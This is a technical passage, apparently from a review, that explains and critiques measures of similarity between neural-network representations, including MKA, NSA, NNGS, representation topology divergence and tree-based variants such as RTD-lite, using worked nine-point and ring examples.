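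Here mᵢ is the distance from i to its nearest neighbour, which therefore gets a weight of 1. The width σᵢ is set separately for each input so that the weights in every row add up to the same total, D. An input with neighbours at distances 2, 3 and 4 gets the same weights as one with neighbours at 5, 15 and 25, because the excess distances (0, 1, 2 and 0, 10, 20) differ only by a constant factor, which σᵢ cancels. MKA therefore depends on the relative spacing of the neighbours but not on how densely packed they are.

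Islam and colleagues centre the rows but not the columns. Since all rows have the same total, the score simplifies to

MKA = (Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ − D²) / √[ (Σ Kᵢⱼ² − D²)(Σ Lᵢⱼ² − D²) ].

If all k neighbours had the same weight, this would reduce to

(mKNN − k/n) / (1 − k/n),

which is neighbour overlap corrected for chance, except that n replaces n − 1. MKA is therefore best understood as a chance-corrected overlap in which closer neighbours count more.

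Its main tests use shapes whose relationship is known. The Swiss roll and the S-curve are bent strips, reduced here to curves in the plane that unroll into the same line. Islam and colleagues placed 1,000 matching points on each. Gaussian CKA with σ at the median distance gave the pair a low score, but CKA with a smaller σ and MKA both detected the match. In another test, 500 points on five concentric rings collapsed step by step onto a single ring, so similarity to the original should fall at each step. CKA at the median width did not show this, but MKA ranked the steps correctly at every k tried.

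Islam and colleagues also tried an intermediate method, kCKA, which is Gaussian CKA with all entries outside the k nearest neighbours set to zero and σ set to the median of the remaining distances. It ranked the rings correctly only for small k.

MKA's insensitivity to k is convenient, but it also makes k a weak way to change the scale. In UMAP the row total is the base-2 logarithm of k, so raising k from 16 to 256 only doubles the total, from 4 to 8. Most of the additional neighbours must therefore have very little weight. Plain neighbour overlap would work better for a researcher who wants to move from local to global structure by raising k.

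It is also unclear how much the weights contribute on real networks. On the ReSi benchmark, MKA had the best average rank for vision models, CKA had the best for language models, and the measures that focus on near neighbours performed about equally well for graph networks. Islam and colleagues note that kCKA did as well as MKA, and in many cases better. Restricting the comparison to neighbours may therefore matter more than how the neighbours are weighted.

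### Normalized space alignment

*Normalized Space Alignment* proposes two separate terms, one global and one local, and adds them with weights that the user chooses. Both are measures of difference, so zero means a match. The global term is

GNSA = (1/n²) Σ | dᵢⱼ/R − d′ᵢⱼ/R′ |,

where R and R′ are the largest distances of any point from the origin in the two representations. The clouds need centring first, or a shift would change R. The gaps are not squared, so large distances dominate less than in CKA, but all pairs still count. On the nine centred points, GNSA is 0.04 for X and Y and 0.52 for X and Z, which agrees with the other all-pairs measures.

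The local term starts from an estimate of local intrinsic dimension, the number of directions in which the data spread out around a point. If rⱼ is the distance from input i to its j-th nearest neighbour, the reciprocal of the estimate is

(1/k) Σ log(rₖ/rⱼ), with j from 1 to k.

The method computes this quantity in one representation, then in the other, using the same neighbours in the same order. It squares the difference, averages over inputs, and repeats the procedure with the representations swapped.

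At k = 2 the local term is 0 for X and Z and 1.21 for X and Y. Neighbour overlap is 1 for both pairs at this k, but the local term differs because each input's two neighbours swap places in Y. For A1, the neighbours at distances 1 and 3 in X are at distances 3 and 1 in Y, so the logarithm changes sign. The term uses ratios, so multiplying all the distances around one input by the same factor doesn't change it.

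The measure's name can mislead, however, because *Normalized Space Alignment* uses only the global term to compare networks. The results of these comparisons therefore don't test the local term. In the deletion test, the global term reacted sooner than CKA and RTD. In a test with two ResNet-18 networks that differed only in their random initialization, it matched each layer most closely to its counterpart, while CKA failed to do so at one layer and RTD at two.

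Both terms have been used together as a penalty for distorting the data's geometry when training autoencoders, networks that compress their input to a few numbers and then reconstruct it. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the penalty raised the correlation between original and compressed distances from 0.80 to 0.95, but the share of each point's 100 nearest neighbours that survived compression rose only from 0.62 to 0.63. An autoencoder trained with RTD as its penalty had a lower distance correlation, 0.84, but kept 0.71 of the neighbours. It also kept more neighbours on a set of clothing pictures, though not on the other two datasets. Adding a local term to the penalty evidently doesn't guarantee that the autoencoder will preserve neighbours.

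Training also creates a problem of scale, because the network processes a small batch of inputs at a time. An average over all pairs is about the same in a batch as in the full set, but a point's k nearest neighbours are farther away in a batch, so a fixed k covers a wider neighbourhood. *Normalized Space Alignment* proves convergence only for the global term and advises adjusting k to the batch.

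### Induced neighbourhood graphs

Tavares and colleagues draw an arrow from every input to its k nearest neighbours in each representation. They then discard the distances and average the Jaccard overlap between each input's two sets of neighbours. This measure is called nearest neighbour graph similarity (NNGS), but it is the same as the Jaccard overlap described earlier and uses no paths, loops or other features of the graph as a whole.

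The paper's contribution is mainly in the tests. Tavares and colleagues altered artificial clusters in four ways and compared the results with CKA:

| Alteration | Linear CKA | Gaussian CKA, σ = 3 | NNGS, k = 5 | NNGS, k = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two clusters scaled differently | 0.86 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| The same, with clusters of unequal size | 0.10 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Noise inside clusters | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.99 |
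| Clusters moved around | 0.16 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.63 |

The last two rows repeat the contrast between Y and Z with many more points. The second row is less expected, because linear CKA fell from 0.86 to 0.10 once the clusters differed in size, even though the scaling did not change the nearest neighbours. So for the same kind of alteration, CKA can vary greatly with how many inputs come from each group.

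They also checked the scores against performance on real tasks. In GloVe, a set of word vectors, analogies such as "country to capital" work best if the two groups of words have the same layout. Across categories of analogy, accuracy correlated at 0.86 with NNGS and 0.74 with linear CKA. In the second task, CLIP classified pictures by matching them to captions such as "a photo of a dog". Across different wordings of the caption, accuracy correlated at 0.77 with NNGS (k = 3) and 0.71 with CKA. Both results favour NNGS, the second only slightly. With 100 classes, k = 3 already covers 3% of the points, so the second result is about how classes lie relative to one another, not fine detail within them.

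### Fixed distances and fixed numbers of neighbours

| Measure | What sets the scale | What it keeps | What it discards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian CKA | σ, one distance for all inputs | Distances near σ | Differences among much shorter or much longer distances |
| Topological RSA | l and u, two percentiles of all distances | The order of distances between l and u | Differences below l and above u |
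| MKA | k, with a separate width for each input | Relative spacing of the k nearest | Local density and everything beyond the k nearest |
| NSA, local term | k | Ratios of distances to the k nearest | Local density and most of what lies beyond |
| NSA, global term | Nothing | All distances, after rescaling | Overall size |
| NNGS | k | Which inputs are the k nearest | All distances |

Measures that use a fixed number of neighbours can miss a change in a cluster's width that measures using one distance for all points detect. Suppose cluster C in X becomes three times as wide, with its points at 60, 63 and 69, and nothing else moves. Each input's neighbours stay in the same order of distance, so neighbour overlap and NNGS remain at 1 for every k. At k = 2, MKA and the local term of NSA also show no change, because all distances inside C have grown by the same factor. A hard threshold at 1.5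 detects the change because C1 and C2 are no longer neighbours, and the correlation with the original drops to 0.80. Gaussian CKA at σ = 1, without the diagonal, drops to 0.85.

If C contains the lorries, the network now spreads them out more but keeps the same ones next to each other. Anyone studying how finely a network distinguishes members of a class would want the score to fall, which requires a fixed distance. But a distance suited to tight clusters is too short to include any neighbours in loose ones. With σ = 1, the widened cluster C contributes almost nothing to the score, so the score would barely change if the order of C's points later changed.

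## How representation topology divergence works

Persistent homology raises a distance threshold from zero to the largest distance and records what changes along the way, so there is no need to choose a single threshold. Representation topology divergence (RTD) does this for two representations at once and records where they differ.

### Clusters, loops and bars

Ballester, Casacuberta and Escalera (2023), in *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis*, name persistent homology as the most common topological tool in the studies of neural networks they surveyed. The usual procedure has four steps:

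1. Pick a threshold and link every two points whose distance is no greater.
2. Wherever three points are all linked to one another, fill in the triangle between them. Four points that are all linked make a solid tetrahedron, and so on for larger groups.
3. Raise the threshold and repeat until every point is linked to every other.
4. For each cluster, loop or void, note the threshold at which it appears and the one at which it disappears.

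A cluster here is a set of points connected by links, directly or through other points. A void is a hollow enclosed by triangles, like the inside of a ball. Each feature has one bar, which runs from the threshold where the feature appears to the threshold where it disappears. The barcode is the set of all bars.

The nine points of X start as nine clusters. At a threshold of 1, A1 merges with A2, and the same happens in B and C. At 2, the third point of each group joins the other two. A and B merge at 17, the distance from A3 to B1, and C joins them at 37. Each merger ends one bar, so X has three bars of length 1, three of length 2, one of 17, one of 37, and one that never ends. The data form three groups, which we can see from the lack of mergers between 2 and 17. X has no loop bars, because points on a line can't form a loop that stays open.

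A loop appears, for example, in 100 points evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1. Neighbouring points are 0.06 apart, so the loop forms when the threshold reaches 0.06. It lasts until the threshold reaches 1.75, when three points about a third of the way round from one another are all linked and the triangle between them covers the middle of the circle. The loop's bar therefore runs from 0.06 to 1.75. Without the filling in step 2, every three linked points would count as a loop, and no loop would ever be filled.

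Long bars usually reflect the shape of the data, while short ones can be accidents of sampling. *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (2026) reports roughly 238 loop bars in a random Gaussian cloud with no structure.

A barcode also doesn't show which input is at which position. X, Y and Z occupy the same nine positions, so they have the same barcode. The usual way to compare two barcodes, as Ballester and colleagues describe, is to pair bars with similar start and end points and measure the remaining differences. The result is zero for any two of X, Y and Z, so a comparison of neural networks needs a measure that depends on which input is at which position.

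### Building RTD

Barannikov, Trofimov and colleagues proposed a solution in *Representation Topology Divergence* (2022). They merge the two representations into one graph and compare each representation with it to find what that representation lacks, instead of comparing two finished barcodes.

1. Draw 500 inputs at random and compute their distance matrix in each representation.
2. Divide each matrix by its 0.9 quantile, the value that 90% of its distances do not exceed. This makes the two sets of distances roughly comparable in size.
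3. For every pair of inputs, take the smaller of the two rescaled distances. At any threshold, the resulting union graph links two inputs if at least one of the representations does.
4. Raise the threshold and compare the first representation with the union graph. Start a bar whenever the union graph connects two clusters that are still separate in the first representation, or contains a loop that the first representation lacks. End the bar when the difference disappears.
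5. Add up the lengths of the bars.
6. Do the same for the second representation and the union graph, and average the two sums.
7. Repeat with new random samples, ten in all, and average the results.

If w and w′ are the two rescaled distance matrices, the union graph has the distances

uᵢⱼ = min(wᵢⱼ, w′ᵢⱼ),

and the score for one sample is

RTD = ½ [ L(w, u) + L(w′, u) ],

where L is the total length of the bars from steps 4 and 5.

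The union graph never links two inputs later than either representation does, so its clusters merge at the same threshold or a lower one. A merger bar therefore starts at the threshold where two clusters merge in the union graph and ends where they merge in the representation. A loop bar ends either when the same loop appears in the representation or when triangles fill the loop in the union graph.

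The nine points show what the bars look like. All three versions contain the same set of distances, so each has a 0.9 quantile of 60.

| | Bars, in each direction | RTD |
|---|---|---|
| **X with Y** | Three, from 0.017 to 0.033 | 0.05 |
| **X with Z** | One, from 0.28 to 0.62 | 0.33 |

In Y, A3 is 1 unit from A1, so it joins its cluster in the union graph at 1/60, while in X it joins at 2/60. The same happens in clusters B and C, which makes three bars. In Z, cluster C is 17 units from A, so the union graph connects them at 17/60, but in X cluster C stays separate until 37/60.

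The position of a bar gives the scale of the disagreement. X and Y differ at distances typical of a single cluster, while X and Z differ at distances typical of the gaps between clusters. Summing the bar lengths discards this information. Because a disagreement about large distances can produce a much longer bar, the sum ranks Y as closer to X than Z is. In this example, RTD gives the same ranking as RSA and CKA, and neighbour overlap at k = 1 gives the opposite ranking.

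### A ring and a line

If we cut the ring of 100 points between the last point and the first and lay the points out on a line at equal spacing, they keep their order but no longer form a loop.

| Measure | Ring with line |
|---|---|
| Neighbour overlap, k = 2 | 0.99 |
| Pearson RSA | 0.62 |
| CKA | 0.43 |

On the ring, each point's two nearest neighbours are the points on either side. This is still true on the line except for the two end points, which each keep one of their two neighbours. The overlap is (98 + ½ + ½)/100, or 0.99, so anyone who used only this score would miss the change.

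The distance matrices do change, because points near opposite ends of the line were close together on the ring. But an RSA score of 0.62 isn't enough to identify the kind of change, since moving a few clusters around could produce the same score.

RTD gives a separate result for each direction. When the line comes first, the union graph restores the link between the first and last points that the cut removed, which closes the loop. The line alone has no loop at any threshold, so RTD produces a single bar from about 0.03 to 0.59, covering most of the range of thresholds over which the loop could exist. The bar ends well before 0.89, the rescaled distance at which the ring's own loop would fill, because the line supplies shortcuts across the union graph.

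When the ring comes first, there is no loop bar of this kind, because the ring already has the loop. Instead, the rescaling produces 99 merger bars, each about 0.017 long. The line's 0.9 quantile is 69 steps and the ring's is 1.98, so after rescaling, neighbouring points are 0.014 apart on the line and 0.032 apart on the ring. Every link between neighbours therefore forms earlier in the union graph than on the ring. If the line had the same spacing as the ring, without rescaling, all 99 bars would vanish.

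These short bars add up to 1.7, while the loop bar is 0.56 long. The average of the two directions is about 1.1, and three quarters of that comes from the short bars, not the lost loop. The loss is easy to see in the barcode, but the published score is the sum of the bar lengths, which would be large even if no loop were lost.

A loop bar can appear even when neither representation contains a loop. Suppose four inputs lie on a line in each representation, at 0, 1, 2 and 3 in the first and at 0, 10, 20 and 1 in the second. Without rescaling, the union graph takes three links of length 1 from the first representation and a fourth, between the first and last inputs, from the second. These links form a square, which stays open until its diagonals appear at a threshold of 2. The bar reflects a real disagreement, since the first and last inputs are far apart in the first representation and adjacent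 in the second, but neither representation has gained or lost a loop.

### What a score of zero guarantees

If no bars remain in either direction, for clusters, loops or any higher-dimensional features, the two representations have the same barcode and the same features in the same places. For example, whenever one contains a loop, the other contains a matching loop through corresponding inputs at the same threshold. *Torsion in Persistent Homology and Neural Networks* (2025) treats RTD as a measure of how far a representation's features are from matching those of the union graph one for one.

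The standard score guarantees less because it uses only one-dimensional bars. These bars record clusters that merge too early in the union graph and loops that only the union graph has. A loop that the union graph fills in too early produces a two-dimensional bar, which the standard score leaves out. For example, the ring's loop fills at 0.59 in the union graph and 0.89 on the ring. A standard score of zero still guarantees that the same inputs belong to the same clusters at every threshold, as long as the samples include all the inputs.

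Klabunde and colleagues write that an RTD of zero indicates equivalent representations. Such representations are topologically equivalent, but their distances can differ. For example, if three points lie at 0, 1 and 3 on a line, bending the line at the middle point can bring the outer two to 2.5 apart. If the distances are not rescaled, the clusters still merge at 1 and 2. No loop appears, because the third link completes a triangle that fills at once. RTD is therefore zero, although the distance between the outer points has fallen from 3 to 2.5. A distance can change without affecting RTD as long as it neither merges clusters nor opens or closes a loop.

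This freedom may suit a user who cares about clusters and loops, but it means RTD can't replace RSA for checking whether the distances between inputs are similar in two networks' representations.

### What the computation costs

Software can find the bars by running ordinary persistent homology on a larger graph. This graph contains two copies of the inputs, one with the first representation's distances and one with the union graph's. It also contains an extra point, joined to the first copy so that it fills in everything the first representation already has, leaving only the part that is unique to the union graph. *Symmetric Divergence and Normalized Similarity* (Wang and Hu, 2026) describes the same kind of construction for its own variants.

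For 500 inputs, this graph has 1,001 points and about 167 million possible triangles. For 1,000 inputs, it has about 1.3 billion possible triangles, eight times as many. The standard algorithm's worst-case running time grows as the cube of the number of links, triangles and so on, although the algorithm usually runs far faster on real data.

Wang and Hu report that RTD would have taken several days with 1,000 samples, so they used 500. Their experiment compared every pair of ten small image classifiers, layer by layer. There were 45 pairs of networks and 64 pairs of layers for each, or 2,880 comparisons in total. If the several days cover all of them, each comparison would take a minute or more, which is acceptable for two layers but slow for surveying all the layers of a large model.

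Computing time is more of a problem in training, where the score has to be computed repeatedly. Wang and Hu took two hours to train an autoencoder on pictures of clothing with RTD as a penalty. Training took 25 minutes with RTD-lite, a simpler version that counts only mergers.

### Splitting clusters and collapsing rings

Barannikov and colleagues first tested RTD on artificial data for which the correct ranking of differences seemed obvious. One test started with 300 points from a two-dimensional normal distribution. They split the points into 2 to 12 clusters, moved the clusters onto a circle of radius 10, and compared each result with the original cloud. A good measure should show a larger difference with each additional cluster.

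A second test compared 500 points arranged in five concentric rings with versions in which the same points lay on fewer rings, down to one.

| | Rank correlation with the number of clusters | Rank correlation with the change in the number of rings |
|---|---|---|
| **RTD** | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| **CKA** | 0.23 | −0.2 |
| **IMD** | 0.43 | 0.8 |
| **SVCCA** | 0.14 | −0.2 |

SVCCA keeps the leading principal components of each representation and looks for matching directions among them. IMD, the multi-scale intrinsic distance, compares the overall shape of two point clouds without using the pairing of inputs. It did as well as RTD on the rings, but it would find no difference between X, Y and Z.

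The correlations rest on few comparisons, as the ring test has only five arrangements to rank. Wang and Hu repeated the cluster test with seven cluster counts (2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 10 and 12) and also found that CKA hardly responded. This is because three or more equal clusters spaced evenly around a circle have the same variance in every direction, regardless of their number. The components that determine CKA therefore depend little on how many clusters there are.

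The "right" order in the cluster test is also open to dispute. Two clusters on opposite sides of the circle are 20 units apart, but with twelve clusters, neighbouring centres are only 5.2 apart, so the twelve are arguably closer to being a single cluster. Tulchinskii, Voronkova and colleagues (2025) gave this interpretation in *RTD-Lite*, after finding that their merger-only score fell steadily as the number of clusters grew. Full RTD has the same merger bars, so its rise must come from loop bars. Given the four-point example, many of these loops may exist only in the union graph. RTD's perfect correlation therefore doesn't show that it counts clusters.

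### The UMAP test and the missing rival

The third test used real data, the handwritten digits of MNIST. Barannikov and colleagues made two-dimensional plots of the digits with UMAP, varying its n_neighbors setting. This sets how many neighbours UMAP uses for each point, so low values favour local detail and high values favour the overall layout. Plots made with similar settings should resemble each other more than plots made with very different ones. RTD followed that pattern, but CKA did not. When Wang and Hu reran the test, CKA again failed to follow the gradual change, and RSA behaved much like CKA.

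The paper's appendix adds two more measures for comparison, CKA with a Gaussian kernel and the loss function of a topological autoencoder. None of the measures in the paper is a form of neighbour overlap, which would have been the obvious one to include in the UMAP test, since that test varies how many neighbours UMAP takes into account.

Neighbour overlap would probably have passed the cluster test. If the points are split into c random groups and each group moves as a block, distances within a group don't change, and about 1/c of a point's original k nearest neighbours end up in its own group. They are still the nearest points in that group, so they all appear in the new list, and points that were originally farther away fill the remaining places. The overlap is therefore about 1/c for any k smaller than the group, and it falls steadily as the number of clusters rises, from 0.5 with two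 to 0.08 with twelve.

A similar test by Islam and colleagues gives direct evidence for the rings, because MKA, a weighted form of neighbour overlap, ordered every step correctly.

The three tests show that RTD responds to changes that CKA and SVCCA miss, but not whether it adds anything to a count of shared neighbours. In their slides on the paper, Barannikov and colleagues say that RTD "often outperforms" CKA, IMD and SVCCA, which fits the evidence. They also report that RTD correlates closely with how often networks disagree in their predictions, which is a more demanding test than any of these drawings. The ring and line are better evidence for the value of topology than the original tests, because neighbour overlap at k = 2 barely changes in that example.

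### No upper bound, and a dependence on n

CKA and neighbour overlap have a maximum of 1, but RTD has no upper limit. A value of 0.33 for X and Z can't be interpreted on its own, and it isn't comparable with the 1.1 for the ring and line because one comes from nine points and the other from a hundred.

The effect of the number of inputs depends on the dimension of the cloud. The distances at which clusters merge in X add up to 63. For n random points in a cloud with d dimensions, this total grows roughly as n^((d − 1)/d), so doubling n multiplies it by about 1.4 in two dimensions and 1.9 in ten. The sum of the merger bars is the difference between two such totals, so it should grow at a similar rate. On a ring or a line, d is 1 and the total hardly changes, so 200 points instead of 100 would again give merger bars that add up to about 1.7.

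Always using 500 inputs makes scores easier to compare, but it also makes the comparison of representations coarser. If the 500 come from a set of 50,000, an input's nearest neighbour in the sample is on average about its hundredth nearest in the full set. Averaging over ten samples makes the score steadier but doesn't recover the finer detail. Two networks could have completely different sets of ten closest images for each photograph and still get a low RTD.

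### The 0.9 quantile

Wang and Hu call the division by the 0.9 quantile heuristic, and say that it can't remove all differences of scale. The ring and line showed one consequence, and another is that moving a single cluster can create bars everywhere else. Suppose cluster C in X moves from 60, 61 and 63 to 600, 601 and 603. The 0.9 quantile rises from 60 to 600, so after rescaling, every distance inside the clusters and between A and B is a tenth of what it was. In the direction that starts with the original X, RTD has a bar for every merger inside the clusters and for the merger of A and B, 0.39 in total, although none of those distances changed before rescaling. In the other direction, it has one bar of 0.35 for C's actual move.

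RTD between the two versions is 0.37, slightly more than the 0.33 for exchanging two clusters in Z. Yet such a move doesn't affect neighbour overlap at any k. Researchers who want to know which features changed can look at the bars themselves and check whether a change in the quantile could have produced them.

### Unequal directions

Averaging the two directions makes RTD symmetric, but their values can differ widely. In Wang and Hu's version of the cluster test, one direction exceeded the other by 13.1 with two clusters and by 7.7 with twelve.

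Much of this also seems to come from the rescaling. Tulchinskii and colleagues prove that the merger bars in one direction add up to the representation's total of merger thresholds minus the union graph's total. The union graph is the same in both directions, so the gap between the two sums equals the difference between the representations' own totals. By a rough calculation, these totals are about 18 for the single cloud of 300 points and 4.5 for the two clusters, whose 0.9 quantile is seven times as large. That would account for nearly all of the 13.1.

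The direction with more bars is often the one whose points are more evenly spread, because its distances shrink less in the rescaling. A large gap between the directions can therefore arise even when neither representation has richer topology. To address this, Wang and Hu propose a symmetric variant called SRTD. It compares the union graph with a graph that links two inputs only if both representations link them, so it needs only one computation.

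### A few long bars

Wang and Hu also warn that a few very long bars can dominate the sum. They used the merger-only versions of RTD and SRTD to compare sixth-layer representations of 1,000 sentences from StereoSet, a dataset for measuring stereotypes in language models. A single bar made up most of the score, so the score mostly described one pair of inputs. Full RTD includes the same merger bars as the merger-only version, so it should have the same weakness.

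Their second illustration is less convincing because each score is mainly the sum of hundreds of short bars, much as in the ring and line. On 1,000 question–answer pairs from TruthfulQA, the merger-only SRTD between a Qwen mathematics model and a DeepSeek model distilled from it was 80. The three longest bars were 0.60, 0.59 and 0.56, together about 2% of the total. For a pair of unrelated models with a score of 47, the three longest made up 1.5%.

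The long bars are still informative individually, because each merger links two particular inputs. The longest bar for the Qwen and DeepSeek models linked two questions with the same answer, one about which relatives it is illegal to marry in Canada and the other about the UK. One model evidently places these questions at nearly the same point, while the other places them far apart. Finding that pair with RSA or CKA would require a further search through the distance matrices.

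## Spanning-tree measures, and whether topology captures what the others miss

Most of the computation in full RTD goes into loops. Mergers between clusters take much less computation to find because the minimum spanning tree contains all of them. This tree is the set of n − 1 links with the least total length that connects all n inputs. Several measures from 2025 and 2026 compare two representations using only such trees.

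### Why clusters merge at the links of the tree

Take the 36 distances in X and add the links one at a time, from shortest to longest. Most links don't change the clusters. When the link between A1 and A3 arrives at a threshold of 3, for example, the two points are already connected through A2. Only a link between two separate clusters causes a merger, and nine points need eight mergers to become one cluster. The eight links that cause them in X are:

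| Links | Length |
|---|---|
| A1–A2, B1–B2, C1–C2 | 1 |
| A2–A3, B2–B3, C2–C3 | 2 |
| A3–B1 | 17 |
| B3–C1 | 37 |

Kruskal's algorithm, published in 1956, builds the minimum spanning tree in the same way. It goes through the links from shortest to longest and keeps a link only if its ends are not yet connected. You et al. prove the match by noting that, at every step, the kept links produce the same clusters as all the links considered so far. A link therefore merges two clusters exactly when the algorithm keeps it.

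The resulting network has the least possible total length because each kept link, when added, was the shortest one leaving either of the two clusters it joined. A network without that link must connect those clusters through another link at least as long, so replacing it with the kept link never makes the network longer.

The tree also shows when any two inputs first join the same cluster: at the length of the longest link on the path between them. The path from A1 to C1 runs through the rest of A and all of B, and its longest link is 37. The eight distances in the tree are therefore enough to determine every merger, without the other 28.

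If some distances are equal, there may be several minimum spanning trees, and the software needs a rule for choosing one. The rule in You et al. favours inputs early in the list. If all distances were equal in both representations, this rule would pick the same tree for both, and the measure would report perfect agreement.

### Four scores from two trees

Let T(w) be the length of the minimum spanning tree for the distance matrix w. RTD-lite, which Tulchinskii and colleagues introduced, compares it with the tree of the union graph u, which takes the smaller of the two distances for every pair of inputs:

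RTD-lite = T(w) − T(u).

Since the length of each tree link is a merger threshold, this difference measures how much later, in total, mergers happen in the representation than in the union graph. The second direction uses T(w′) in place of T(w), and the usual score averages the two directions. A slower version of the algorithm also returns the individual bars, one for each link in the union graph's tree, though many have length zero.

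Wang and Hu add an intersection graph v, which takes the larger of the two distances and so links two inputs only once both representations do. Their symmetric score is

SRTD-lite = T(v) − T(u).

SRTD-lite equals RTD-lite plus a mirror-image score, T(v) − T(w), which measures how much later the clusters merge in the intersection graph than in the representation. Wang and Hu state that SRTD-lite lies between these two scores. Under the formulas, this can be true only if SRTD-lite is halved, because the sum of two positive numbers is larger than either.

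Normalized topological similarity (NTS), from the same paper, replaces lengths with ranks. One version, NTS-E, takes every pair of inputs linked in at least one of the two trees and computes the Spearman correlation between the pairs' distances in one representation and their distances in the other. The other version, NTS-M, uses the thresholds at which the pairs end up in one cluster instead of the distances. Neither version needs the division by the 0.9 quantile, because rescaling doesn't change ranks.

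H0 skeleton overlap, from You and colleagues, ignores lengths altogether and counts shared links:

skeleton overlap = (number of links in both trees) / (n − 1).

H0 is the part of homology that deals with clusters.

The last two scores have very different chance levels. A tree contains n − 1 of the n(n − 1)/2 possible links, which is a fraction 2/n of them. Shuffling the inputs of one representation therefore gives an expected skeleton overlap of 2/n, or about two shared links however large n is.

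NTS-E can be well below zero for unrelated representations. Each representation's tree has links that are short in that representation but mostly of ordinary length in the other. If tree links are shorter than nearly all other distances, this pattern alone gives a correlation of about −0.75. An NTS-E of zero can therefore mean considerable agreement.

All four scores need little more than the distances and two or three trees. Tulchinskii and colleagues report that on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, RTD-lite took 3.75 minutes and CKA took 36, while full RTD ran out of memory. In Wang and Hu's timings on 5,000 to 30,000 images, NTS-E was the fastest of the tree measures and RTD-lite was the slowest, partly because it needs three trees.

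### Adding lengths and counting links

For the nine points, without rescaling, the results are:

| | X with Y | X with Z | Which is closer to X |
|---|---|---|---|
| **RTD-lite** (0 = match) | 3 | 20 | Y |
| **SRTD-lite** (0 = match) | 13 | 63 | Y |
| **Skeleton overlap** (1 = match) | 3/8 | 6/8 | Z |
| **NTS-E** (1 = match) | 0.38 | 0.87 | Z |
| **NTS-M** (1 = match) | 0.62 | 0.95 | Z |

The trees of X, Y and Z all have length 63. In the union graph of X and Y, two links of length 1 connect the points within each cluster, which shortens the tree by 1 per cluster, to 60. In the union graph of X and Z, cluster C connects to A at 17 instead of to B at 37, which shortens the tree by 20. Dividing these reductions, 3 and 20, by the 0.9 quantile, 60, gives the 0.05 and 0.33 found earlier with full RTD, because loops contribute nothing in these two comparisons.

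The tree of points on a line joins each point to the next, so we can count shared links by listing the points from left to right. In Y the order within A is A1, A3, A2, so only the link A2–A3 is also in the tree of X. The same happens in B and C, which makes three shared links. Z shares all six links inside the clusters with X, but neither of the two between them.

RTD-lite and SRTD-lite therefore agree with RSA and CKA, and the other three agree with neighbour overlap at k = 1, although all five use the same trees. Bar lengths are distances, so adding them up gives most of the weight to the two links between clusters, which make up 54 of the 63 units of length in X. Counting or ranking the eight links instead gives most of the weight to the six short ones.

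With more inputs per cluster, the short links can make up most of the total even when lengths are summed. If 1,000 classes of 50 images form well-separated clusters, the tree has 49,000 links inside classes and 999 between them. The links between classes would have to average about 49 times the length of those inside to make up half of the total. If they are ten times as long, they make up 17%. Whether RTD-lite mainly reflects large-scale structure therefore depends on the data.

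### How global is skeleton overlap?

You et al. use skeleton overlap as the global counterpart of neighbour overlap. They formally extend the earlier example of six points in two groups to any k, with k + 1 evenly spaced points in each group and a gap of 2k + 2 between the groups. Only the spanning tree links the two groups. They add that individual links in a global structure need not be long.

This proves that the tree contains information the neighbour lists lack, but not that the score depends much on it. With k = 10, the tree has 21 links between 22 points, and only one link crosses the gap. If a second representation joined the groups through a different pair of inputs and changed nothing else, skeleton overlap would still be 20/21, or about 0.95.

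Most of the other links are local in the ordinary sense. Shi and colleagues point out that if no two distances are equal, the tree contains the link from every input to its nearest neighbour. A tree without that link would have to connect the input through a longer one, and swapping the two would reduce the tree's total length.

Each nearest-neighbour link connects at most two inputs to their nearest neighbours, so these links make up more than half of any tree. For points scattered evenly at random, the share is about two thirds on a line and rises towards three quarters in high dimensions, where fewer inputs are each other's nearest neighbours. Two representations that agree on every nearest neighbour must therefore have a skeleton overlap above one half, however differently they arrange the groups.

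In the nine-point example, even the links between clusters don't reflect how the clusters are arranged. Y leaves A, B and C where they were, but its tree joins A to B through A2 instead of A3, and B to C through B2 instead of B3, so neither link counts as shared. X and Z also share none of their links between clusters, so the whole difference between 3/8 and 6/8 comes from links inside the clusters.

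NTS-M avoids this problem because A and B merge at 17 in both X and Y, whichever inputs form the link. It still ranks Z above Y because most of the links it compares lie inside clusters.

Calling the tree global is defensible in one respect, because a link belongs to it only if no chain of shorter links connects the same two points, and such a chain can run through distant parts of the cloud. But a score that weights every tree link equally mixes local and global structure, and is usually mostly local. This may help explain why You and colleagues found that skeleton overlap and neighbour overlap rank pairs of real models almost identically.

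### The cluster test again

In 2026, Wang and Hu reran the cluster test, which splits a cloud of 300 points into 2 to 12 clusters around a circle. The difference measured by SRTD, SRTD-lite and NTS grew with each increase in the number of clusters. RTD-lite gave the reverse ranking, as it had for Tulchinskii and colleagues.

Wang and Hu conclude that a robust measure needs the intersection graph. They don't adopt the earlier explanation that many clusters on a circle resemble a single cluster. A rough calculation suggests that the reversal comes from dividing by the 0.9 quantile.

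If the original cloud is split at random into c groups, each group has fewer points spread over the same area, and the trees inside the groups have a combined length about √c times that of the original tree. With unit variance, the original tree is about 55 units long. Including the gaps between groups, the tree of the split cloud is about 93 units long for two groups and 207 for twelve.

Without rescaling, the union graph's tree would stay near 55, because short links already connect all the points in the original cloud. Averaged over the two directions, RTD-lite would then rise from about 19 for two clusters to about 76 for twelve, like the other measures.

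The 0.9 quantile is about 3 for the original cloud and 20 or 21 for the split ones. After rescaling, distances inside the split cloud's clusters are about a seventh of those in the original, so the union graph uses the split cloud's distances there. The union graph's tree now gets longer as the clusters thin out, while the original cloud's tree stays at 18, so the difference between the two lengths shrinks. SRTD-lite still rises because the intersection graph uses the original cloud's larger distances inside clusters, which makes its tree grow faster than the union graph's.

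Both trends therefore come largely from the points thinning out, so SRTD-lite's success here is only weak evidence that it responds to the number of clusters itself.

NTS passes the test for a simpler reason. About 1/c of the original tree's links join two inputs that end up in the same group. These links all survive, because removing other points can't create a shorter chain between their ends, while the other links become long. Skeleton overlap would therefore fall to roughly 1/c, as neighbour overlap would, so a count of shared neighbours would be enough to pass this test. Neither paper tests neighbour overlap.

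### What the tree versions give up

A tree can't contain a loop, so the tree for the ring of 100 points is the ring with one of its 100 links missing. The tree for the line made by cutting that ring also has 99 links, and at least 98 of them are in both trees. If the points have the same spacing on the ring and the line, RTD-lite without rescaling is zero. The tree measures therefore miss the change in the only example so far where a topological measure clearly identified a change that the non-topological ones could not.

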